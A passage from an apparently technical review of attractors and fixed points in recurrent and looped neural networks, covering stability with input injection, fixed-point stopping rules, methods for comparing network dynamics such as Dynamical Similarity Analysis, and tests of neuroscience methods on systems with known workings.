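So X₁ also returns to itself after one full round, and the same argument works for every later layer. Blayney and colleagues call these states cyclic fixed points. For example, suppose one layer applies h → 0.5h + 1 and the next applies h → 0.5h − 1. The state settles into a cycle, going from −2/3 to 2/3 and back in each pass. Neither value is a fixed point of either layer, since repeating the first layer alone would bring the state toward 2 and repeating the second alone would bring it toward −2.

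Attention also settles as the layer's input settles. Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern changes from one pass to the next by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. They also found that each pass tends to go through a sequence of attention patterns like the one in an ordinary transformer from first layer to last. Repeating the sequence can still improve the state. In Huginn, the accuracy of simple classifiers that read answers to science questions from the state rose for about ten passes and then levelled off.

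### Why feeding in the input helps

To explain the role of input injection, Blayney and colleagues write one pass as

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e),

where A and B are matrices and R contains everything nonlinear. The spectral radius of A is the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue. Without input injection, the residual stream carries the old state forward unchanged, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1. Nothing in the linear part pulls the state back.

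With input injection, the model joins h and e into one vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix. A is the half of this matrix that acts on h. For a large D × D matrix of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, the spectral radius is about σ√D. Xavier initialisation, a common way to set initial weights, gives σ = √(2/(3D)) here, so the spectral radius of A starts at about 0.82. After training, it was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other converted models. At 0.48, the linear part alone would eventually roughly halve a disturbance at every pass.

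Stability depends on R as well as on the spectral radius of A. The rule h → 0.5h + tanh(h) has a linear part of 0.5, but its slope at 0 is 1.5, so 0 is unstable. Conversely, h → h − 0.5 tanh(h) has a linear part of 1, but every state moves towards 0. A reliable test needs the Jacobian of the whole pass. The equation also doesn't apply to Ouro or Huginn, because both rescale the residual stream itself.

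Blayney and colleagues therefore also compared untrained 12-layer models with different designs. None was stable without input injection, and most were stable with it. The exception was Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps. Convergence can thus come from a model's design, as in Hannagan's image classifier, and is not by itself evidence of learning.

One of the unstable designs looked stable when the researchers measured only the direction of the state. The state's length grew without limit, so each pass changed its direction less and less. Anyone who defines attractors by direction, as Jacobs and colleagues did, has to rule out this kind of growth.

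### What happens with extra passes

Looped models are attractive partly because a user could run more passes on a hard problem than the model ran in training. Blayney and colleagues cite earlier results in which extra passes made Ouro worse, while Huginn stayed the same or improved. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show that stability explains the difference in results.

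For a controlled test, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae, with 140 million parameters, in which a single number ρ replaced the matrix A. The number of passes varied during training, averaging 8 and never exceeding 16, and they then tested the models with up to 128 passes. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and the model became worse at predicting text once the number of passes exceeded the training range. With ρ = 0.25, the length of the state and the quality of the predictions stayed steady. Since little else differed between the models, this is much better evidence that instability makes the predictions worse.

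Once a stable model's state has reached a fixed point, another pass returns the same state and therefore the same answer, so settling is not evidence that extra passes help. Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

Some looped language models use so few passes that their long-run behaviour hardly matters. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compares coding models trained with one to four passes. The two-pass model solved 64.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 43.0% for the one-pass model and 27.6% for the three-pass model. Each model ran with the same number of passes it was trained with, so the drop at three passes doesn't show that the state became unstable.

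*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model that runs each layer twice before moving to the next. In a comparison using a smaller model, this order overtook the usual one after about 1.2 trillion tokens of training. Such a model never repeats a whole block of layers, and its update rule changes after every second step, so its fixed points are as hard to interpret as those of an ordinary transformer.

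### Tokens and networks that behave differently

Some tokens may not settle even in models that mostly do. Geiping and colleagues, who built Huginn, and Pappone and colleagues both reported in 2025 that the states of some tokens follow orbits or drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues looked for such cases and found that they were rare and that the vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point. Because each token attends to earlier ones, a single orbiting token can keep later tokens moving.

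Whether a network settles can also depend on its random initial weights. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained fifteen tiny looped transformers, each with a state of 16 numbers, to decide whether an input was positive or negative. In some trials the input disappeared partway through, so the network had to remember its decision. All fifteen networks classified the input correctly on every test trial.

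Kim then followed the fixed point for one decision while increasing the evidence for the other, and found several outcomes:

- In some networks the fixed point met a saddle and both disappeared, as happens to the lower fixed point of the unit h → tanh(2h + u) when u passes about 0.533. This is called a fold.
- In one network a complex pair of eigenvalues reached magnitude 1. The fixed point remained but became unstable, and the state began to move around it, initially at about one turn every 42 passes.
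- In others the fixed point survived all the evidence that Kim tried.

Among ten networks that differed only in their initial weights, five had a fold, one developed the rotation, one kept its fixed point and three started with only one stable state. The linear part had a spectral radius of 0.90 in every network, so keeping the radius below 1 did not prevent the rotation.

These differences affect how many passes a decision takes. Just past a fold, the ghost of the lost fixed point delays the state by a time proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the distance past the fold. The single unit follows this law: its delay is about 44 steps at u = 0.54 and about 88 steps at u = 0.5346, which is a quarter as far past the fold. If problems are spread evenly over ε, the share that needs more than N passes falls as 1/N², so doubling the number of passes allowed cuts the unsolved share to a quarter.

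In seven networks with a fold, Kim predicted the delays to within a few per cent from derivatives at the fold, without fitting anything to the measured times. The network with the rotation did not follow this law. Kim tested only one such network, and has not tested whether large looped models behave like either kind.

### Are the fixed points correct solutions?

Researchers have studied attractors most directly in small looped models that solve puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, has two parts that update at different rates. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a simpler version of this design, with 7 million parameters. Both models take in a whole puzzle, such as a Sudoku grid, and output every cell at once. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

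Huang, Geng and Kolter (*Equilibrium Reasoners*, 2026) propose that such models work by learning attractors that correspond to correct solutions. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult puzzles, an ordinary network of 42 separate layers solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of new ones. A network that repeated two layers 21 times used the same number of layer evaluations and solved 32.6% of new puzzles. Repeating the layers more times and changing the training procedure raised this to 84.8%.

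They then made two further changes to training, starting from random states and adding a little noise at each step, to make correct attractors reachable from more starting states. The resulting Equilibrium Reasoner solved 86.4% of the puzzles with 16 iterations, the length used in training, and 93.0% with 64. It solved 99.8% when the researchers ran 128 random restarts of 64 iterations each and, for each puzzle, selected the restart whose state was changing least at the end.

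Extra iterations help a state that is already in the right basin of attraction, while restarts help when correct and wrong attractors coexist. If 30% of starting states led to the correct attractor, at least one of ten random restarts would reach it 97% of the time, but the model would still need a way to identify which one.

Huang and colleagues warn that convergence does not guarantee a correct answer. They ran 512 random starts on each of 256 puzzles and found that some puzzles had both correct and wrong attractors, while others had no correct attractor. In a TRM without their training changes, choosing the restart that had settled best could do worse than a majority vote, because the state sometimes settled firmly on a wrong answer. They do not report how often this happens.

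In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) searched directly for fixed points that decode to the correct Sudoku solution. They found one for 55.2% of puzzles in HRM and 86.1% in an Equilibrium Reasoner. These shares are close to the models' accuracies in the same study, 55.4% and 89.9%, which suggests that most correct answers correspond to fixed points. For the remaining puzzles, the search does not show whether the models settle on wrong fixed points or fail to settle.

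### A fixed point as a stopping rule

A model that stops when its state stops changing can use few passes on easy problems and many on hard ones. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, built this rule into a 7-million-parameter model called FPRM. At each pass they compute

r = ‖z − f(z)‖ / ‖f(z)‖,

where z is the state, f is one pass and the bars stand for the largest entry of a vector. The model stops when r falls below a threshold, for example 0.1.

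This rule fails if the state oscillates around a fixed point without approaching it. FPRM then takes only part of each step, replacing z by ηf(z) + (1 − η)z, where η is between 0 and 1. The fixed points stay the same, because this expression equals z exactly when f(z) = z. An eigenvalue λ becomes ηλ + 1 − η. For example, an eigenvalue of −1.05 makes the state alternate with growing swings, but with η = 0.5 it becomes −0.025 and the oscillation dies out almost at once. An eigenvalue of 1.05 becomes 1.025, which is still unstable. Taking partial steps works only if the real part of every eigenvalue is below 1. The program reduces η whenever r has not improved for several passes.

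FPRM learned to track successive rearrangements of five objects from sequences of up to 32 steps, and reached 98.1% accuracy on sequences of 128 steps. It used more passes for longer sequences. It also took longer on harder Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, but Park and Rusch found only a weak correlation of 0.20 between the number of blank cells and FPRM's stopping time.

FPRM's reported accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme varies. Movahedi and colleagues report 94.2%, while Park and Rusch measured 91.5% with the published model and 83.7% after retraining it. Rusch co-authored both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the differences.

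In Park and Rusch's test of the stopping rule, FPRM stopped on every Sudoku puzzle, and 8.9% of its answers were wrong. On mazes with a single solution, it stopped on 96.4%, and 1.8% of those answers were wrong. These error rates are upper limits on how often FPRM stopped at a wrong fixed point, because it can also stop while the state is still moving slowly or when η becomes too small.

A threshold on r is also much stricter for some kinds of motion than for others. If the remaining displacement is d, the next pass moves the state by 1.98d when the eigenvalue is −0.98, but by only 0.02d when it is +0.98. The same threshold would therefore stop the model 99 times farther from the fixed point when the state approaches from one side than when it alternates between sides. An alternating state may also keep the model running long after its answer has stopped changing.

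### Removing one oscillation

Park and Rusch tested whether a single oscillation delays settling by changing the size of that oscillation and nothing else. They did this in FPRM and HRM:

1. Find a fixed point that decodes to the correct solution, and compute the Jacobian J of one pass there.
2. Find the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude, r. Keep the case only if this eigenvalue is negative or belongs to a complex pair, so that the slowest motion oscillates.
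3. Run the model until its state is close to the fixed point. Use the left eigenvectors to split the remaining displacement into u, the oscillating part, and e, the rest.
4. Multiply u by 1, ½ or 0 and leave e unchanged. Do this only once, and then let the original model continue.
5. Predict the later states from J, and compare them with the model's actual states.

Near the fixed point, the two parts follow u(t+1) = S u(t) and e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t), where S, A and B come from J. The oscillation evolves by itself but keeps pushing on the rest of the state. Even if e would settle quickly alone, it has to wait for u to die out. Its settling time is therefore roughly

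ln(1/δ) / (−ln r),

where δ is how close to the fixed point the state must come, starting from a distance of about 1. For δ = 0.001, the numerator is 6.91. With r = 0.98 the time is 6.91/0.0202, or about 342 steps, and with r = 0.8 it is 6.91/0.223, or about 31.

A small example shows what the three settings should do. Suppose that the oscillation, u, and the rest of the state, e, both start at 1 and update as u → −0.98u and e → 0.8e + 0.5u. If we leave u alone, e stays within 0.001 of zero from step 280 onwards. If we halve u at the start, e does so from step 245, and if we remove u, from step 31. Halving u brings e within this range only 35 steps earlier because u still decays at the same rate.

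The Jacobian closely predicted how much the rest of the state changed in the real networks when the researchers rescaled the oscillation, how this effect developed over later passes, and how many steps removing the oscillation saved. The method worked for two kinds of motion. In FPRM, the state jumped from one side of the fixed point to the other, turning by a median of 179.7 degrees per step. In HRM, it spiraled slowly, turning by 3.9 degrees per step.

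Park and Rusch fitted nothing to the later states, and they intervened in the original network instead of an approximation. This makes the result much stronger than a match between an eigenvalue and an observed rhythm. However, they chose only correct fixed points and intervened when the state was already close to one, where any smooth rule is nearly linear. The test therefore explains the end of the process but little of how the network found the solution.

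Factoring out the slowest mode also has a moderate effect on total settling time. It reduced the median by about a quarter in FPRM, from 218 to 162 layer evaluations, and by an eighth in HRM, from 768 to 672.

### Suppressing the oscillation too early

Park and Rusch damped the oscillation in FPRM by estimating the direction in which the state alternated and halving the component of each later update in that direction. When they started before the answer had stabilised, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points, which suggests that the oscillation does more than delay the answer. Starting afterwards had no effect.

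As a control, they removed the same amount of motion along a direction that did not oscillate, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The comparison suggests that the alternating motion contributes to finding the answer. However, the estimated loss from removing the alternating motion is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 13.1 points that overlaps the control's interval of 0 to 2.8. The early direction also came from the network's recent updates, not from the Jacobian at the solution, so it may not be the same mode as in the settling test.

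Park and Rusch therefore designed QRR, a model that treats each token's vector as a list of complex numbers and gives the same answer if all the numbers for one token are rotated by the same angle. Its state can keep rotating in this way, and the model stops when the state no longer changes in any other way. A state that turned by 10 degrees at every pass would never meet FPRM's stopping rule but could meet this one.

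QRR solved 97.9% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. It stopped after a median of 27 passes, compared with 122 for FPRM, and only 0.1% of the answers it stopped at were wrong. On the remaining 2% of puzzles, it did not stop within 35,000 passes. On mazes, QRR gave slightly fewer wrong answers than FPRM (1.5% compared with 1.8%) but took slightly longer to stop.

QRR also differs from FPRM by carrying momentum from one pass to the next, but momentum does not explain its low error rate. Without momentum, QRR stopped on only 79.6% of the Sudoku puzzles, and its answers were still wrong on just 0.1% of those. FPRM's block with momentum added gave wrong answers on 23% of puzzles. A version of QRR that had to rotate all tokens by the same angle solved 91.3% of the puzzles but never met the stopping rule, because its tokens kept rotating separately after the answer had settled.

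## Comparing the dynamics of different networks

Kim's looped transformers all classified their inputs correctly, but networks that differed only in their initial weights had different fixed points. Studying only one network would not have revealed this. To generalise from one network to others, or from a network to a brain, researchers need to define "the same dynamics" and find a way to measure it.

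### When two systems count as the same

The standard definition of equivalent dynamics is topological conjugacy. Two systems with update rules f and g are conjugate if there is a continuous function h, with a continuous inverse, such that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x of the first system. Updating the first system and then translating its state with h gives the same result as translating first and then updating the second system. The function h therefore maps every trajectory of the first system onto a trajectory of the second, including fixed points onto fixed points and cycles onto cycles of the same length.

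Conjugate systems can run at different speeds. For example, the rules x → 0.5x and y → 0.125y are conjugate through h(x) = x³, because (0.5x)³ = 0.125x³, but a disturbance lasts three times as long under the first rule. Conjugate systems can therefore differ in a way that matters for memory. Conjugacy can also be too strict a test. Slightly weakening the connections in the pair of averaging units destroys its line attractor, so the original and weakened pairs are not conjugate, even though they behave almost identically for several steps.

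The geometry of two systems' states is a poor guide to whether the systems are conjugate, because different dynamics can produce the same path. A unit with the rule h → h + u that starts at 0 and receives an input of 0.1 at every step moves through the states 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A unit with the rule h → 0.5h + u that also starts at 0 moves through the same states if its inputs are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. But if noise adds 0.01 to the state, the error persists in the first unit and halves at every step in the second. The first unit sums its inputs, while the effect of each input on the second decays, so the second needs increasingly large inputs to follow the same path.

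Conversely, different shapes can have the same dynamics. Suppose two networks each store an angle θ that advances by 10 degrees per step. One has the state (cos θ, sin θ), a flat circle, and the other has (cos θ, sin θ, 2 cos 2θ), a bent ring. On the circle, the state for 0 degrees is 2 units from the state for 180 degrees and 1.4 from the state for 90 degrees. On the bent ring, these distances are 2 and 4.2. Matching the states that have the same θ is still a conjugacy.

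### Similar fixed points in thousands of networks

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tested which properties recur across network designs. The study combined four kinds of recurrent network (plain, update-gate, GRU and LSTM) with two activation functions, three sizes and four penalties on large weights, and trained each combination from 30 random starts. This gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, producing sine waves, and adding up whichever of two noisy inputs the context indicated.

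To compare the geometry of two networks' activity, they kept each network's main principal components and looked for linear combinations of them that correlated strongly between the networks. On this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function.

To compare dynamics in the memory task, they turned each network's fixed points into a graph:

1. Find the fixed points and make each one a node.
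2. Start the network 100 times a small distance from each fixed point, and record which fixed point it reaches.
3. Give the connection from node i to node j a weight equal to the share of runs from i that ended at j.
4. Put the nodes in a standard order, based on the output at each fixed point, and write the weights as a matrix.
5. Take the Euclidean distance between two networks' matrices.

For the unit h → tanh(2h), the nodes are −0.958, 0 and 0.958. The rows of the matrix are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1). The middle row is split because runs that start near 0 can end at either of the other two nodes. If another network's middle row were (0.45, 0, 0.55), the distance between the two matrices would be 0.07, which could easily arise by chance with 100 runs.

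The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. However, Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to discard networks that didn't have the most common number of fixed points. These were fewer than 10% of the total, but discarding them makes the networks look more uniform. The method could not have compared Sussillo and Barak's network with three independent one-bit units, because the network had 26 fixed points and the units have 27.

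All the sine-wave networks had the same arrangement as Sussillo and Barak's, with an unstable fixed point for each frequency. In the context task, all the designs had approximate line attractors, but the layout of the fixed points varied with the activation function. Gated networks spread the total over several slow modes, while plain networks used only one.

Trained and untrained networks could resemble each other geometrically more than two trained networks with different activation functions did. In any geometric comparison, high similarity may therefore reflect a shared activation function rather than the task.

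### Different solutions to the same task

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) found much more variety. In its first task, a network of two units had to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 units of time. Across 10,000 training runs from random weights, some networks developed a stable fixed point near the target and some developed a limit cycle there. Others passed through the target and then decayed to zero. All these solutions perform the task correctly because it specifies the state at only one moment.

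They then trained 400 plain networks on each of three larger tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses between 20 and 50 steps apart and must produce a third after the same interval. Some networks used separate paths through state space to time the two intervals. Others started a 50-step countdown at the first pulse, and the second pulse moved the state back to an earlier point on the same path. Both solutions work during training, but if the second pulse never comes, the networks that use a countdown still respond when it runs out.

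To classify the solutions, Turner and colleagues ran each network for long periods with and without inputs. They merged regions of state space that had the same output, past and future, which reduced each network to a small graph. Four graphs covered 93% of the 400 interval networks. The architecture affected how common each solution was, and the most common solution among GRUs never appeared in the plain networks.

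The results of Turner and colleagues conflict less with those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues than they seem to. When Turner and colleagues examined the context task, they found that networks differed only in degree. They suggest that the tasks on which networks vary less require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own tasks required one only at the end of a trial.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what makes solutions vary, using 3,400 networks and four tasks. They measured variation, or degeneracy, at three levels:

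- **Behaviour:** how much the networks' errors differed when trials or delays were twice as long as in training.
- **Dynamics:** the average distance between networks according to Dynamical Similarity Analysis, a method described below.
- **Weights:** the average difference between connection matrices, after reordering the units to match as well as possible.

Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, whether the researchers added inputs and outputs, lengthened the delay or required a second kind of answer. Harder tasks also made the networks behave more alike on the longer trials. Training that changed the networks' internal features more strongly also made their dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. Larger networks and penalties that constrained the connections reduced variation in dynamics, weights and behavior.

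The effect of requiring a second answer gives some support to the explanation by Turner and colleagues, since a network that has to produce more answers has less freedom in how it computes. The weight result is harder to interpret, because the distance between two networks' weights would also grow if harder tasks simply led to larger weights. Doubling every weight in both networks, for example, doubles the distance between them.

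A task may have solutions that training rarely finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks one after another and penalizing each new network if its activity could be linearly predicted from that of earlier ones. In every task tested, this produced networks that kept information in changing patterns of activity, without fixed points or slow manifolds. Some performed better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions. A layout of fixed points that appears in thousands of ordinary networks may therefore be the easiest solution to learn rather than a requirement of the task.

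### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Graphs of fixed points require the update rule. For recordings, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) in *Beyond Geometry* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Record the activity of both systems at regular intervals.
2. Join each recorded state to several earlier ones to make a longer vector. This is a delay embedding.
3. Reduce these vectors to r coordinates with equal variance, and find the r × r matrix A that best predicts each set of coordinates from the one before.
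4. Compare the two matrices by finding the rotation or reflection C that makes them most alike:

d(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖,

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The delay embedding recovers information that a single measurement lacks. For example, the current position x of an oscillator with a period of 12 steps does not determine which way it is moving, but two successive positions do. They also determine the next position through the linear rule x(t+1) = 1.73x(t) − x(t−1). For nonlinear systems, a longer embedding can make a linear rule approximately correct, for the reason given earlier for Koopman methods.

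Step 4 ignores the choice of axes. The distance between the matrices [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.9]] is 0, because swapping the two axes turns one into the other.

Ostrow and colleagues validated DSA on several kinds of system. In one test, they simulated three noisy models of decision-making: one with two stable points, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable point. They tuned the inputs so that all three followed the same average paths, as in the example with h → h + u. A geometric comparison could not separate the models, but DSA identified them almost perfectly from the noise around those average paths.

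The reverse test used 240 networks that had learned the three-bit memory task. Comparing their geometry separated them by architecture, but their DSA distances were close to zero. Ostrow and colleagues consider this correct because Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found the same attractors across architectures, so the test depends on that earlier result being correct.

In a more independent test, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, on a scale from 0 to π, when a ring attractor was bent without being broken. When the ends of a line attractor were gradually joined to form a ring, the distance stayed near zero until the line was almost closed, then jumped to nearly π/2.

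### Where the comparison fails

A DSA distance depends on the number of delays and the size of the matrix, both of which researchers choose. In the tests above, Ostrow and colleagues used between 10 and 100 delays and between 50 and 1,000 coordinates. A distance of 0.3 therefore means little by itself. Huang, Singh and colleagues kept the settings fixed within each task and compared recordings from the same network with each other, which shows how large the distance can be when the dynamics are the same.

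A more basic problem is that DSA does not test for conjugacy, as Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA*. Step 4 alone gives a distance of only 0.2 between [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] and [[1.1, 0], [0, 0.5]], which are not conjugate because every disturbance shrinks under the first matrix and some grow under the second. It gives a larger distance, 0.85, between the first matrix and [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.5]], even though these two are conjugate. The change of coordinates that connects them is a shear, which no rotation can reproduce.

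If the two recordings cover corresponding states, giving all coordinates equal variance in step 3 largely removes the effect of a shear, but not that of a curved change of coordinates. Godara and colleagues took a rule that contracts towards one point and relabelled its states with increasingly wavy functions. All the resulting systems were conjugate to the original, but their DSA distance, scaled for the size of the matrices, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8.

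They propose an alternative, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), which considers only matrices that correspond to an actual relabelling of states:

1. Choose a family of possible relabellings h.
2. For each h, calculate the matrix P that describes how it changes the measurements.
3. Calculate ‖PA₁ − A₂P‖/‖P‖, which is zero if h carries one fitted rule onto the other.
4. Take the smallest value over the family.

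CSA's distance never exceeded about 0.08 in the same test, but the researchers had given it a family that contained the correct relabelling. Nobody knows such a family for a brain and a network. Godara and colleagues present CSA as a way to isolate the mathematical problem, not as a finished tool.

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) describes a quicker variant of the procedure. Another recent paper, *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, applies a measure that compares the average paths and the fluctuations around them, so it can use the noise without fitting a rule from one step to the next.

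### Separating inputs from internal dynamics

DSA also has no term for the input, so it may classify two identical networks as different because they received different inputs. *InputDSA*, by Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), fits x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) to each network, where u is the input. For each fit, the matrix K = (B, AB, A²B, …) lists the effect of one input pulse after successive steps. InputDSA compares the two networks' K matrices by finding the rotation that best aligns them. For h → h + u the list begins 1, 1, 1, and for h → 0.5h + u it begins 1, 0.5, 0.25. Given different inputs, these two units could follow the same path, but their responses to a pulse differ. One can also use the same rotation to compare A and B separately.

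When only some of the neurons are recorded, an input may reach unrecorded neurons first and affect the recorded ones later. A simple fit therefore wrongly counts part of the internal dynamics as the effect of the input. InputDSA uses a method from control engineering to estimate the hidden state from past activity and inputs. In one example, with two variables recorded from each simulated 20-variable system, it scored 0.83 at grouping the systems by how inputs affected them, compared with 0.19 for the simple fit, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation.

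The true inputs to a brain region are rarely available, so Huang, Ostrow and colleagues also tried substitutes in a simulated reaching task. Even with random numbers as inputs, comparisons of A remained close to the correct ones. This suggests that A can be compared without the true inputs, but it also means that good agreement on A is not evidence that a substitute is right. Comparisons of B depended more on how closely the substitute matched the true input.

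They applied the method to recordings from four rats that had to turn towards the side with more clicks. Once a rat had apparently made up its mind, the measured effect of the clicks on the neural state fell by a median of 48%.

InputDSA assumes that inputs add to the state, so it may misrepresent inputs that change how strongly neurons respond to one another. It also works less well when the input depends on the state. This second limitation could affect *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026), which compares networks that control simulated agents. Each network's inputs include its agent's previous action, which depended partly on the network's state.

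### What a match with a brain would establish

Suppose DSA gives a small distance between the activity of a network and a monkey performing the same task. How informative this is depends on how other networks compare. Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that if a property appears in every network that learns the task, we should expect it in the brain too. Finding it there suggests that the brain and the networks face the same demands, but it is not evidence for one network design over another. We could learn more about the brain's circuits from a property that varies between designs, if the match is not due to something incidental such as the activation function.

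A match between a network's dynamics and brain recordings is most useful when it excludes alternatives. For example, if the recordings were close to many networks with line attractors and far from equally accurate networks with two stable points, that would be evidence against the second mechanism. This comparison needs more than one network of each kind, because *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* found several mechanisms for one task and recommends checking results across independent training runs. It also needs the distances between animals and between repeated recordings from one animal, as baselines for the distance between brain and model.

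Huang, Singh and colleagues found that networks could become more alike in their dynamics while their weights became less alike, so even a perfect match between the dynamics of a model and a brain would not reveal the brain's wiring. It also would not guarantee that the two behave alike outside the recorded conditions. For example, an experimenter who always delivered the second pulse to the interval networks would not see the countdown run out.

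Perturbations would make the test harder to pass by accident. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues suggest applying the same known stimulation, such as a pulse of light to selected neurons, to both the brain and the model and comparing the responses. A single pulse would distinguish the two units that followed the same path. For a brain experiment, the experimenter would also have to decide which model units correspond to the stimulated neurons.

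## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Similar dynamics in two systems do not show how either works. Researchers can test whether an analysis can recover a mechanism by applying it to a system they already understand and checking the answer.

### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

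Engineers can explain this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on circuits, such as those that add the numbers in two registers (small internal stores). The circuits are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording judged each method by how close it brought them to this explanation.

They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game, so a neuroscientist who called some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken.

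For tuning curves, they counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. Some transistors were strongly tuned, including five whose curves they show, although none of the five directly controls brightness. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that they act independently, but shuffled data were a very poor match for how often many transistors switched together. Recordings of neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation, and neuroscientists often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. The chip produces this combination with very simple interactions. Averages over regions of the chip also had brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.

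Finally, Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activity of all the transistors as a combination of a few shared signals that never fall below zero. They extracted six signals from the chip as it ran Space Invaders and compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. Some matched the clock that times the chip's steps, and another matched the switch between reading and writing memory. But finding these signals does not reveal that the chip executes instructions or what any instruction does.

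Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found structure but did not explain how the chip processes information. They had recorded every transistor, so a lack of data could not have caused this failure.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor is built very differently from a brain. Neurons are slow, analogue and noisy, they work in parallel, and each has far more inputs than a transistor. The brain also evolved over a very long time, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. But they argue that several of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is deterministic and has only one type of transistor and far fewer modules. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

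The objection is stronger for trained networks. Most of them respond smoothly to small changes, but each transistor in the simulated chip is either on or off, so nobody can displace the chip's state slightly and watch whether the displacement shrinks or grows. The chip also runs whatever program is in its memory, so it makes little sense to look for the transistors responsible for one game. The small recurrent networks described earlier have no separate program, but language models are more like the chip because they take instructions from their prompts.

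The games were also poor experiments. Jonas and Kording say that lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Driscoll and colleagues had this kind of control over their networks' tasks, and their lesions impaired the tasks the researchers expected. The processor study is a good reason to distrust lesions, tuning curves and dimensionality reduction when the task is uncontrolled, but it did not directly test the dynamical methods, because Jonas and Kording did not search for fixed points or linearise the system.

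### A line attractor that isn't there

Neuroscientists often fit a model to recorded activity and then look for attractors in the model. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this method on two simulated networks of 500 units that both add up an input over time but do so in different ways.

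In both networks, a unit's activity decays with a time constant τ unless something sustains it. A real eigenvalue λ of the connection matrix, if below 1, changes the time constant to τ/(1 − λ). The first network was an approximate line attractor, with one eigenvalue of 0.999 and all the others at 0.2. The second was a feedforward chain, with all its eigenvalues at zero. Each pattern of activity in the chain excites the next and then fades, so the chain retains an input only while the signal is travelling along it.

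The researchers recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five internal variables, giving it the true input. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well. Some neuroscientists count a model as having a line attractor if the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between its two longest time constants is above 1. Both models scored above 6, so their slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. The test therefore indicated a line attractor in both networks, which was correct for the first network but wrong for the chain.

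We can see how the error arises in a chain of just two units, where b excites a:

τ da/dt = −a + b + noise

τ db/dt = −b + noise

Suppose we record only a and fit the equation τ da/dt = −a + wa + noise, where w is the weight of a on itself. The correct value of w is 0, because neither unit excites itself. But b's input to a makes the two tend to have the same sign, so the fitted w includes part of b's influence. If the noise gives b a variance of 1, the covariance of a and b is 1/2 and the variance of a is 3/2. With unlimited data, the fit gives w = (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3, which makes the time constant 1.5τ instead of τ.

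The error grows with the length of the chain. If we record only the last of D units, the formula in Qian and colleagues gives a time constant of about 2√(D/π) τ when D is large. This is about 11τ for 100 units and 25τ for 500, although the last unit's own time constant is τ. Longer recordings do not reduce the error, but pushing the unit would expose it. After 5τ, less than 1% of the push would remain in the real unit, while the model fitted to the 500-unit chain would predict that 82% remains.

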